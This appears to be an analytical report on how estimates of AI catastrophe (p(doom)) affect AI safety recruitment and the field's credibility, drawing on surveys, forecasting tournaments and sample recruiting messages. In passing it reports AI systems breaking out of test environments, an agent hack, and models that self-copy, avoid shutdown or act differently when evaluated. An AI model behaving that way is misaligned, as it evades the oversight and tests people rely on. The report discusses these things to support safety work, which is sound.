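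The audience was self-selected. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and 13 were retired. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed that AI should be a global priority, so a typical student audience might react differently. This was also a single event, and Soares helped write the study of his own talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened for an hour to a speaker who clearly hoped they would.

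For recruiters, the biggest gap is that nobody asked whether people intended to act, or checked later whether they had. Gates's interviews with AI researchers changed their beliefs much more often than their work, and the Harvard talk may have done the same.

The answers also suggest that people can support action without a very high estimate. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience wanted AI risk to be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or more. So at least 36% of the audience wanted it to be a priority while putting the risk below 40%.

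### A warning that 100 million people saw

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly in a race towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and gave his estimate of above 10% within a decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

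Coxon left two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People have more reason to believe a warning when the speaker gave up money to give it. A recruiter who repeats Coxon's message from a salaried job in AI safety can't count on the same trust.

His post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike posted a nearly identical warning when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and it drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", drew about one million. If an alarming message were enough to attract attention, these posts should have done much better.

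Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. Americans had turned against data centres that spring, and the backing of Anthropic's own staff made the story harder to dismiss. Attention also leads to more attention, because people find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, whether or not it's true. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September after a hack by OpenAI's agents and the company's breakthroughs in mathematics. Lambert also says that "fear sells", which supports recruiters who want to use it, though fear alone hadn't drawn nearly as much attention to Leike's warning.

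Politicians responded quickly. In 2025, Soares quoted Senator Ted Cruz complaining that regulation would set the United States behind China. In September 2026, Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Soares could reasonably count this in favour of blunt warnings, but by then AI systems had also become much more capable, and some had broken out of their test environments.

However, the episode doesn't test a very high estimate, because Hubinger's "above 10%" is only a high one by this report's definitions. It was still frightening enough to make headlines, so recruiters who believe the risk is about 10% don't need to exaggerate it to get attention.

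### Many worried people and few new recruits

A week after the resignation, the polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Donald Trump's. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human deaths mean what they say, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

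These answers can't be converted precisely into a p(doom), because the question, as reported, doesn't give a time span or a probability for each answer. The published results also don't include an earlier round of the same poll, so we can't tell from them how much of this concern Coxon caused. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention after the post in *AISN #81*, but note that the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

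Many people also wanted governments or companies to act. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. According to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026), millions of people supported human control of AI. These views matter to politicians, but expressing them requires almost nothing of people.

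Far fewer people have changed careers. The 17% who were almost certain would amount to about 45 million American adults. MATS, a well-known fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, had 527 alumni in total when it was recruiting for autumn 2026. If one in 10,000 of those 45 million people moved into AI safety, they would number 4,500, more than eight times the MATS total. Believing in a high risk isn't sufficient, because most of the 45 million lack the training for research and MATS has limited places. People also need enough money to take an opening. Most people who complete MATS do seem to stay in the field, since MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security.

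There don't seem to be any public figures on whether applications, course enrolments or donations rose after September. Some of the effect could come later, because people who became worried in September may have had nothing to apply for. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) says that most programmes recruit once or twice a year, for short periods, and that applications for many of the coming winter's programmes had closed by October. MATS closed applications for its autumn programme in June, three months before Coxon resigned.

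The limited evidence doesn't suggest that many people came forward to help. In late November, Vael Gates, who had founded a grassroots campaign group since the 2022 interviews, published *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026). Gates wrote that too few people were acting on what was probably a short opportunity to slow AI down, and that grassroots groups were badly underfunded. An appeal for money naturally stresses the shortage, but this one would be odd if September had brought these groups plenty of money and volunteers.

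*Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (2026), by an organiser who posts as keesbrinkmans, describes a similar experience at a small programme for people who want to found AI safety organisations. The team advertised it everywhere they could and expected a rush of sign-ups, but two days later they had five, three of them spam. The slow start isn't surprising, since few people can come to San Francisco at a week's notice. The organisers then recruited people by asking them directly, ended up with 30 participants and had to turn others away.

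### When fear leads people to act

Health campaigns have used frightening messages, which psychologists call fear appeals, for decades. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening version made students more worried and more eager to be vaccinated, but it didn't get more of them vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked and a request to plan when they would go. Of that group, 28% got the injection, compared with 3% of those who only read about the danger.

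Later research is more favorable to fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals had a small to moderate positive effect on average. The effect was larger when the message described something people could do, and when they needed to do it only once. The paper found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. A 2000 review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, however, found that people reacted most defensively, for example by avoiding or denying the danger, when a message was very frightening but gave them little confidence that they could do anything about it.

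These results may not carry over to AI safety recruiting, because most of them come from health risks, such as smoking, that people can largely remove by changing their own behavior. Nobody can escape an AI catastrophe that way. A career in AI safety also takes years, while the Yale students only had to get an injection. If anything, someone who hears a very high estimate needs more help finding a useful first step than those students did.

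The wording of an estimate can make action seem more or less possible. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim, and companies could decide not to build it. The Harvard question was likewise conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded. A listener can put the risk at 70% on that assumption and still think that governments could prevent a disaster. By contrast, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. A student who accepts that figure sees one chance in 10,000 of avoiding catastrophe, and might sensibly decide to spend the remaining time with family.

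A way out for governments still doesn't give individual listeners anything to do, though. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, proposed a partial remedy in *Memo* (2026). People would join a group called Firebell by endorsing a statement that AI is an emergency, and would then spread the message. Suggested actions range from raising the subject with family at Thanksgiving to ringing bells outside AI companies when they take a dangerous step. Almost anyone could do these things, which fits the research on fear appeals. But Firebell was still only a plan in November, and its main activity would be recruiting more members, so someone would still have to help a few of them become researchers or policy advisers.

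Frightened people may also avoid the subject, as Gowers did until he had agreed to a small, specific role. If he is typical, a recruiter who follows a very high estimate with a request to change careers will scare off some people who would have agreed to read a paper or advise a project. It is harder to say how many would despair, because neither the Harvard survey nor Politico's reported results covered despair.

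### People who reject the number

Other listeners won't be afraid, because they don't believe the estimate. Lambert, an AI researcher, considers extinction so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing, but takes seriously the risk of AI causing disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A recruiter who opens with a 60% chance of extinction is starting with the claim Lambert is least likely to accept, instead of asking for help with a problem Lambert already thinks is real, such as protecting power stations from AI hackers.

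Potential recruits include many such people, among them the 43% of Field's respondents who thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated. Suppose a recruiter addresses 100 people like Field's respondents, and a moderate estimate would persuade five of them to take a course. If a very high estimate drives away the 43 who think the risks are overstated, five of the other 57 must sign up to match that result. If everyone was equally likely to sign up under the moderate estimate, the rate among those who stay must rise from 5% to about 8.8%, a 75% increase.

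That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because people who find the risks overstated were less likely to sign up anyway. If they were half as likely as the others, the rate among those who stay would have to rise by only about 38%. A very high estimate might raise it that much with an audience like the one at Harvard, where most people put the risk at 40% or more before Soares spoke. It would be much less likely to work at a machine learning conference, where more of the audience would resemble Field's respondents and the recruiter would have to win over people who had come to hear about something else.

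## What very high estimates do to the field's credibility

Someone who rejects a very high estimate may stop trusting everyone else in AI safety, including people whose estimates are far lower. Several writers attacked p(doom) in September 2026, after Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Some critics think nobody knows enough to give any number. Others object only to very high numbers, or suspect that people in the field agree because only worried people joined. A recruiter who has a good answer to one of these complaints may not have one to the others.

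### Whether anyone can put a number on extinction

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". AI has never caused an extinction, so there is nothing to calculate a probability from, whereas weather forecasts rest on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a hundred years of flights. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) adds that journalists hear "10%" from someone who leads alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting such events. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave the number out.

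That would make their warnings as hard to judge as Christiano's "meaningful risk". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that experts escape blame for bad predictions by keeping them vague. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable and set a deadline. Hubinger's estimate does both, but its details still get lost when Shendruk restates it as a 10% chance by 2030, which shortens the time frame from a decade to about four years.

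*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* defends numerical estimates by arguing that a probability can express how strongly someone believes an event will happen, even one that can happen only once. Gold accepts that such numbers help people compare and revise their beliefs, so Gold's disagreement with the paper is mainly about whether to use them in public.

Experts have forecast better than the public on questions that have since been resolved, contrary to Shendruk's stronger claim that they guess no better than anyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. The group's median forecasts were also much more accurate than a typical individual's, which counts against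 Shendruk's view that averaging baseless numbers gives one baseless number. However, these questions covered things like test scores and the price of hydrogen a few years ahead, and individual forecasters still did worse than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Nobody knows whether their skill extends to predicting extinction.

In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) worries more about trust. As a first-year student, Cantrill joined a prank in which computer science students told people in a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading through the machines. People pulled out cables and lost their work, and some wouldn't believe the pranksters when they confessed. Cantrill concludes that the public has to rely on experts, who therefore need strong evidence before they raise an alarm. The comparison is unfair to Hubinger, who believes what he says, but a frightening claim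 is hard to take back.

A speaker can reduce the problem by admitting how little evidence supports the number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A lower number wouldn't have satisfied Gold or Shendruk. Superforecasters who put extinction at 0.38% had no past AI extinctions to study either, so anyone who rejects Hubinger's 10% for lack of data has the same reason to reject 0.38%.

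Harford has another doubt about forecasts, which better data wouldn't remove. Planners at a mainframe computer maker once forecast world demand for computing power without asking what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast might not have warned them about laptops. Similarly, a recruit who hears "10%" doesn't learn what might go wrong or what to work on.

### Long chains and many routes

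People who find very high estimates unsupported often point out how many things would have to go wrong. Companies would have to build extremely powerful AI, fail to give it safe goals and fail to notice in time, and the AI would need a way to kill people who were trying to stop it. If a disaster requires five steps, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 33%. With ten such steps, it is 11%.

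A sceptic needs to refute only one step in the argument. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport disputes the first step, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, disputes a later one, arguing that engineering takes work in the physical world as well as intelligence, and that robots can't yet do that work.

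People with high estimates tend to combine the risks from several routes to disaster. An AI system might turn on its makers, a terrorist might use one to design a virus, or a war fought with AI might escalate out of control. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Risk also accumulates over time, so a 0.1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over a thousand years.

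Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to organise the dispute by listing four ways in which humanity might survive:

- AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that leave people alone.
- People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, p(doom) is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 66%. The table shows how likely each protection must be to work, if all four are equal, to produce a given p(doom).

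| p(doom) | Chance that each protection works |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 75% |
| 6.25% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1.3% |

Shendruk lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%. Someone who arrives at that figure by this method must think that each of the four protections almost certainly fails, and should be ready to explain why. An estimate of 0.38% also requires confidence, because it assumes that each protection will probably work. Cappelen and colleagues think p(doom) is at least about 5%, but they are looking thousands of years ahead and include near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, so their figure doesn't contradict a lower estimate of extinction by 2100.

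A weakness of the method is that the answer depends on how many items are on the list. Someone who gives every protection a 50% chance of failing gets 6.25% from a list of four and 0.4% from a list of eight. Steps and routes are also rarely independent. An AI system clever enough to escape its overseers would probably find the later steps easier too, so a sceptic who judges each step in isolation will underestimate the risk. A competent government might close several routes at once, so someone who treats them as separate dangers will overestimate it. If the five 10% routes always succeeded or failed together, the total would be 10% instead of 41%.

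Each side frames the question so that the other has to do the explaining. People who expect life to go on as normal ask exactly how AI would kill everyone, and every detail in the reply is another step that might fail. Cantrill complains that Coxon mentioned biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure without elaborating. Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity would survive, and openly aim to shift the burden of proof onto sceptics.

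*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* shows how much a result can depend on such choices. The author starts with 11 reasons why AI might not lead to doom and gives most of them little chance of being right, which leaves a p(doom) of 42.22%. The author then moves this 60% of the way towards 0.88%, the superforecasters' median in 2026 for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and gets 17.42%. A weight of 80%, the author's choice a year earlier, would give about 9%, and averaging log odds with the 60% weight would give about 5%. The author describes the 60% as largely arbitrary. The previous year's estimate was 3.38%, and most of the rise came from a change of method. The two decimal places imply more precision than the author claims, and a recruiter who quoted "17.42%" would deserve Shendruk's criticism.

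### A field of people who were already worried

Suppose 1,000 people consider joining AI safety. Of these, 600 put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 250 at 10%, 100 at 30% and 50 at 70%, for an average of 9.6%. If only people above 20% join, the field will have 150 members with an average estimate of 43%. Now suppose reassuring evidence leads everyone to halve their estimate before anyone joins.

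| Who joins | Members and average p(doom) before the evidence | Members and average p(doom) after it |
|---|---|---|
| Only people above 20% | 150 members, 43% | 50 members, 35% |
| Everyone at 0.5% or more | 1,000 members, 9.6% | 1,000 members, 4.8% |

With the 20% bar, reassuring evidence shrinks the field by two-thirds but lowers its average estimate only from 43% to 35%. However reassuring the evidence, the average among those who join will stay above 20% as long as anyone joins. With the lower bar, the average falls by half, as it should.

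No real field has a rule that strict, but recruitment can have a similar effect. Epoch AI reports that the 421 people who answered the AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey came mainly from the Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Most of them were worried about a catastrophe, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Readers of another newsletter might have answered very differently.

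Who joins the field matters more because people don't seem to change their minds easily when they meet the other side's arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament barely changed the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters. A group's average estimate may therefore depend mostly on whom it let in. Marks says that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried, which could mean that people learn of the danger as they rise, or that the less worried leave sooner. Cantrill points out that a large number of frightened experts can look like evidence in itself, even when many of them became frightened because the others were.

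A belief can be true even if people chose their field because they already held it. Most seismologists probably thought earthquakes were important before they studied them, and they were right. Sceptics are a selected group too. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it, so reassurance from AI developers should also carry less weight. A person who has changed sides is more informative. Coxon spent three years training models before warning against them, although the news didn't cover the many colleagues who did the same work and weren't alarmed.

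Recruiting people with moderate estimates would make the field's later agreement more informative. In the example, 15% of the 1,000 people start above 20%. Suppose that years of study would raise this share to 60% if the evidence for danger is strong and leave it at 15% if the evidence is weak. An outsider who thinks strong and weak evidence equally likely asks a random member for an estimate, and it is above 20%. This answer is four times as likely if the evidence is strong, so the outsider should now be 80% sure that it is. In a field that admits only people above 20%, most members would give an estimate above 20% either way, so the outsider would learn little.

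This works only if members can lower their estimates without losing their jobs or friends, and if outsiders also hear from people who left. If a field recruits people who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% but then makes doubters unwelcome, agreement among its members will be as uninformative as if it had never admitted doubters.

### Whether low numbers are safer

Cautious forecasts of AI progress have done badly, so quoting a 1% chance of catastrophe may not protect a recruiter's credibility. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's participants gave these probabilities to four results that AI systems later achieved.

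| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a further 18 months of forecasts and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was also wrong, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected this to happen in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated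 solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Some of the most alarming forecasts have done well. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with AI systems able to take control from humanity. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has publicly reviewed his 2021 predictions for 2026 in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. That is a good way to earn trust, but only the early part of *AI 2027* has been tested so far.

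People who were right about AI progress could still be wrong about catastrophe, because catastrophe depends on more than progress. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration expected powerful AI by 2100 but put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Someone who has underestimated AI's abilities should raise their p(doom), but how much depends on what they think powerful AI will do.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no direct connection between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about long-term risks. Domain experts expected too much of green technology. They predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 by 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists may expect more change in their own subject than generalists do, which helped their forecasts on AI but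 hurt them on energy.

Effects on the world are also harder to predict than test scores. The worried forecasters in the AI Digest's survey expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Whether a catastrophe happens depends on how companies, governments and the public respond, so a good record of predicting benchmarks is little evidence that someone can predict a catastrophe.

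A low estimate is therefore safe only if the recruiter believes it. A recruiter who thinks the risk is 30% but says 1% will lose the trust of recruits who later hear the higher figure from a colleague. A recruiter who does think the risk is 1% should say so, but avoid basing the estimate on slow AI progress, since that part of the sceptics' case has proved least accurate.

### What survival would prove

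Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years can be compared with what happened by 2029, while most people who hear an estimate for 2100 will have retired long before then. A short deadline makes a claim more accountable and also riskier for the field's reputation.

Suppose an outsider gives equal credence to a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe over some period at 1% and to a worried speaker who puts it higher. If the period ends with humanity still alive and in control, the outsider should trust the speaker less, and the higher the speaker's estimate was, the more that trust should fall.

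| Worried speaker's estimate | Chance of survival if the speaker is right | Outsider's credence in the speaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% |
| 30% | 70% | 41% |
| 70% | 30% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

Humanity's survival would count only partly against an estimate of 30%, which still gives survival a 70% chance, but it would come close to refuting an estimate of 95%. A 30% risk spread evenly over a century implies a risk of only about 1% in the first three years, so the outsider would learn almost nothing about that estimate from humanity surviving until 2029.

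Shendruk observes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* answers that nobody could have lived to record a correct prediction. It also argues that the fair comparison is with leading experts who warned that their own field might end humanity, and it finds only one other case, nuclear weapons. The second answer is better, because people who write down an estimate in 2026 can't dismiss their survival in 2029 as something they were bound to observe. By their own estimate, they might well have died.

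Most audiences won't do this calculation anyway. They will remember that an expert said 30% and that nothing happened. Being right about extinction couldn't restore the expert's credibility, because nobody would be alive to acknowledge it. Andrew Doyle recalls the ecologist Guy McPherson, who predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026, and warns that people will be tempted to dismiss AI researchers in the same way, despite their far better credentials. Critics will also cite experts' mistakes about other subjects. Soon after Coxon's resignation, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) used a failed prediction of Hinton's about jobs against AI warnings in general.

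Stating an estimate's conditions at the start somewhat protects the speaker's credibility. Williams's 70% estimate assumes no regulation or slowdown, so it won't apply if governments step in, but anyone who first hears of that condition in 2029 will take it for an excuse.

The field could also make predictions about smaller events that people will live to check. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that forecasts AI disasters from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. People may learn something about the larger disasters from the smaller ones. In 2026, Forecasting Research Institute panellists said that if AI causes a disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, there is an even chance that it will happen by 2035.

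Such a disaster wouldn't settle much between sceptics and the worried, because superforecasters thought it slightly more likely than the experts did. A useful test is an event whose outcome would change someone's mind. To find such events for *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and ended up with 75 questions. Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had already named one such event, an independent finding that AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A worried researcher who publicly gives that finding a 40% chance by 2030, against the sceptics' 1%, will gain or lose credibility within four years, whatever happens to humanity by 2100.

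## Writing a recruitment message and checking whether it works

Three well-known organisations that bring people into AI safety treat p(doom) very differently in what they write for newcomers. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, discusses it at length. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* reports estimates from several groups without choosing between them. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith asked researchers to review an argument about AI systems that seek power, and their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2023 superforecasters gave Carlsmith estimates with an initial median of 0.3%, and a combined forecast of 1% after working as a team. The staff of 80,000 Hours say they are very uncertain, but think that even a 1% chance of extinction is worth taking very seriously.

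BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety, gives no p(doom) on the pages for its two-hour introduction, *The Future of AI*, or its main course, *AGI Strategy*. Both pages quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027. His forecast makes the subject sound urgent without saying how likely a disaster is. MATS doesn't mention a probability either. Its call for autumn 2026 describes reducing AI risk as one of the world's most "urgent and talent-constrained challenges", then turns to stipends, computing budgets and housing.

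### Deciding what to ask for

A recruiter should first decide what to ask the reader to do, and should put the request in the opening lines. A reader who knows nobody in the field will struggle to find a role without this guidance, and the Yale students were much more likely to get their tetanus injection when they had a map and a plan. The main alternative is to describe the danger and let readers find their own way to help. Some of them will know their skills better than the recruiter does, and the range of useful work is wide. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that organisations were short of managers, accountants and communications staff as well as researchers. A message with a specific request can therefore end with a line inviting other offers.

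The recruiter should then use the break-even calculation to work out the lowest p(doom) at which this request makes sense for this audience. The figure doesn't have to appear in the message. A single threshold for everybody, such as 1%, would be simpler and works for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but it isn't enough to decide whether a particular person should resign. Even after making AI its main focus, 80,000 Hours did not think that everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI (*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025).

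Suppose a request is worth accepting only if the risk is at least 5%, and most of the audience think the risk is 1%. The recruiter can try to raise their estimates or ask for a smaller commitment. Asking for less is usually quicker, and the smaller request still makes sense if the audience is right about the risk.

### What to say about the risk

Next, the recruiter should give a range of informed estimates, each with its outcome and end date. The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians from the 2022 tournament are easy to compare because both groups answered the same question. The message should mention that these estimates are four years old. The full range from Carlsmith's reviewers is less useful because its ends differ by a factor of nearly four million, and a newcomer could reasonably conclude that nobody knows anything.

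One number is easier to remember than two, but readers will assume that the experts agree on it. Leaving numbers out avoids an argument about percentages and suits a short announcement, although anyone who then asks a chatbot will probably get a figure of about 10%. Another option is a picture. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) plots predictions for the next decade, from utopia to catastrophe, by GDP and life expectancy, which shows students that the outcome is open. However, OpenAI's o3 model supplied the GDP and life expectancy figures because the forecasters hadn't predicted them. The plot also doesn't show how likely any scenario is.

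Recruiters can usually wait to give their own estimate until someone asks for it. Colleagues in the same organisation often disagree about the number, and one placed near the top of a message tends to become the only thing people discuss. Nate Soares would call waiting timid, and the criticism is fair for a recruiter with a p(doom) of 60%, because a recruit who learns of that estimate only after changing jobs will feel misled. Recruiters should therefore volunteer their estimate before anyone makes a large commitment. When someone does ask, refusing to answer is the worst choice. An answer such as "About 6% by 2100, counting extinction and permanent loss of control, mostly because I doubt we'd notice the problem in time" gives a sceptic something specific to argue with.

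After the estimates, the message should describe a problem that the reader could work on. BlueDot Impact's *About us* advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. 80,000 Hours lists many candidates. One is to plant fake passwords in an AI agent's workspace so that an alarm goes off if the agent tries to use them, which is concrete enough for an engineer to picture the first week of work.

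The alternative is to let people choose after a broad introduction. BlueDot Impact's outline of its main course puts "Choose your focus" in the fifth and last unit, which suits people who don't yet know where they fit. Letting people choose is also fairer because the field is divided. The experts BlueDot interviewed for its *Course portfolio vision* proposed strategies ranging from central government control over AI training to fully decentralised training. A recruiter who offers one problem is taking a side, and should mention that others in the field would pick a different one. Offering one problem is still the better approach for researchers, since many of those Vael Gates interviewed wanted a specific question or evidence from existing systems.

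80,000 Hours has also moved towards evidence. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who works there, explains that *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* replaced a mostly theoretical article from 2022. But Qureshi's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026) begins with a hunter-gatherer 15,000 years ago who can't imagine cities or aeroplanes. That opening may work well on a general reader, but a machine-learning researcher who dislikes speculation will probably prefer the first article, which includes experiments.

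Finally, the recruiter should name something that would change their mind. For example, they could promise to halve their estimate if outside testers found deliberately planted hidden goals in models nine times out of ten. Answering objections, as 80,000 Hours does with ten of them, is not a substitute. Naming such a test makes the message longer and less confident, and some readers will treat the admitted doubt as a reason not to bother, but it also shows recruits that they may lower their own estimates later without letting anyone down.

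### Two sample messages

This message is for a machine-learning researcher. The offer is invented, but the forecasts are real.

> Would you spend one day a week for three months testing whether language models behave differently when they can tell that someone is evaluating them? Claude Sonnet 3.7 could sometimes tell, and that makes safety tests harder to trust. I can offer a supervisor, computing time and a first set of test cases. You can do this work without expecting a catastrophe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. I think either figure is a good enough reason to spend 13 days finding out whether you like this work. I'm happy to tell you my own estimate. If current models behave the same way in and out of tests, I'll worry less about this problem and will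 say so. If you'd rather work on a different one, I'd like to hear which.

The next is for someone with a secure job auditing a bank's risk controls.

> I'd like you to consider leaving the bank to check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. You've spent twelve years auditing people who didn't want to be audited, and we have nobody who can do that. The post lasts two years, pays about 70% of your present salary and may not lead to another job. I put the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from us by 2100 at 6%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates for extinction alone were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Given your experience, I think the move makes sense even at 2% or 3%, but not if you think the risk is nearer 0.1% or doubt that audits change what companies do. I'd stop recruiting for this post if two years of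 audits had changed nothing. I'd ask you not to resign yet. You could first take a week off for an introductory course, spend a few evenings with us on one company's published rules, and talk to somebody who tried this work and left.

The researcher risks 13 days and will learn something even if the project fails, while the auditor would give up a salary, a pension and whatever good the present job does, and might not get the job back. The auditor may also need to retrain. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of learning and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. Todd was more optimistic about policy, communications and operations, which people without a background in AI can enter within a couple of months, so an auditor's gap between jobs might be short.

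The auditor therefore needs a p(doom) above a higher break-even point and needs to be fairly sure their estimate will stay above it, but the estimate doesn't have to be very high. Someone who still estimates 4% after working through the objections has better grounds for resigning than someone who arrived at 60% after a talk the night before. Doubts about whether audits work matter just as much.

Funding can also reduce how sure people have to be before they leave a job to enter the field. BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who make this move. A grant helps someone who already finds the case good enough but has a mortgage to pay, though it doesn't make the work more useful.

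### What the programmes count

Six to twelve months after sending a message, a recruiter should find out who did what it proposed, who is still doing it, how good their work is and whom the message put off. Current programmes measure some of this.

| Organisation | p(doom) given to newcomers | Outcomes counted |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Estimates from several groups, including 0.00002% to over 77% by 2070 | Job placements, advising calls, hours spent with its content, employers' opinions of applicants |
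| BlueDot Impact | None on its course pages | People trained, grants awarded, graduates in "impactful roles" within six months (25%) |
| MATS | None in its calls for applicants | Alumni working in AI safety, research papers, organisations founded |

Audience size is a poor measure of these outcomes. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships in two and a half years, and its newsletter list doubled from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. But after looking at whom the advertisements had attracted, its staff concluded that this was an expensive way to find promising people and cut the marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

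Employers can judge candidates' quality better than recruiters can. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers about its job board for its *Half-year update*. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, the board had supplied about 21% of the top candidates, but it was also sending more weak ones than in 2024. 80,000 Hours is also careful about claiming credit for placements. By mid-2025 it had run 491 candidate searches for employers, and it knew of only 24 placements in which it thought the search had made some difference.

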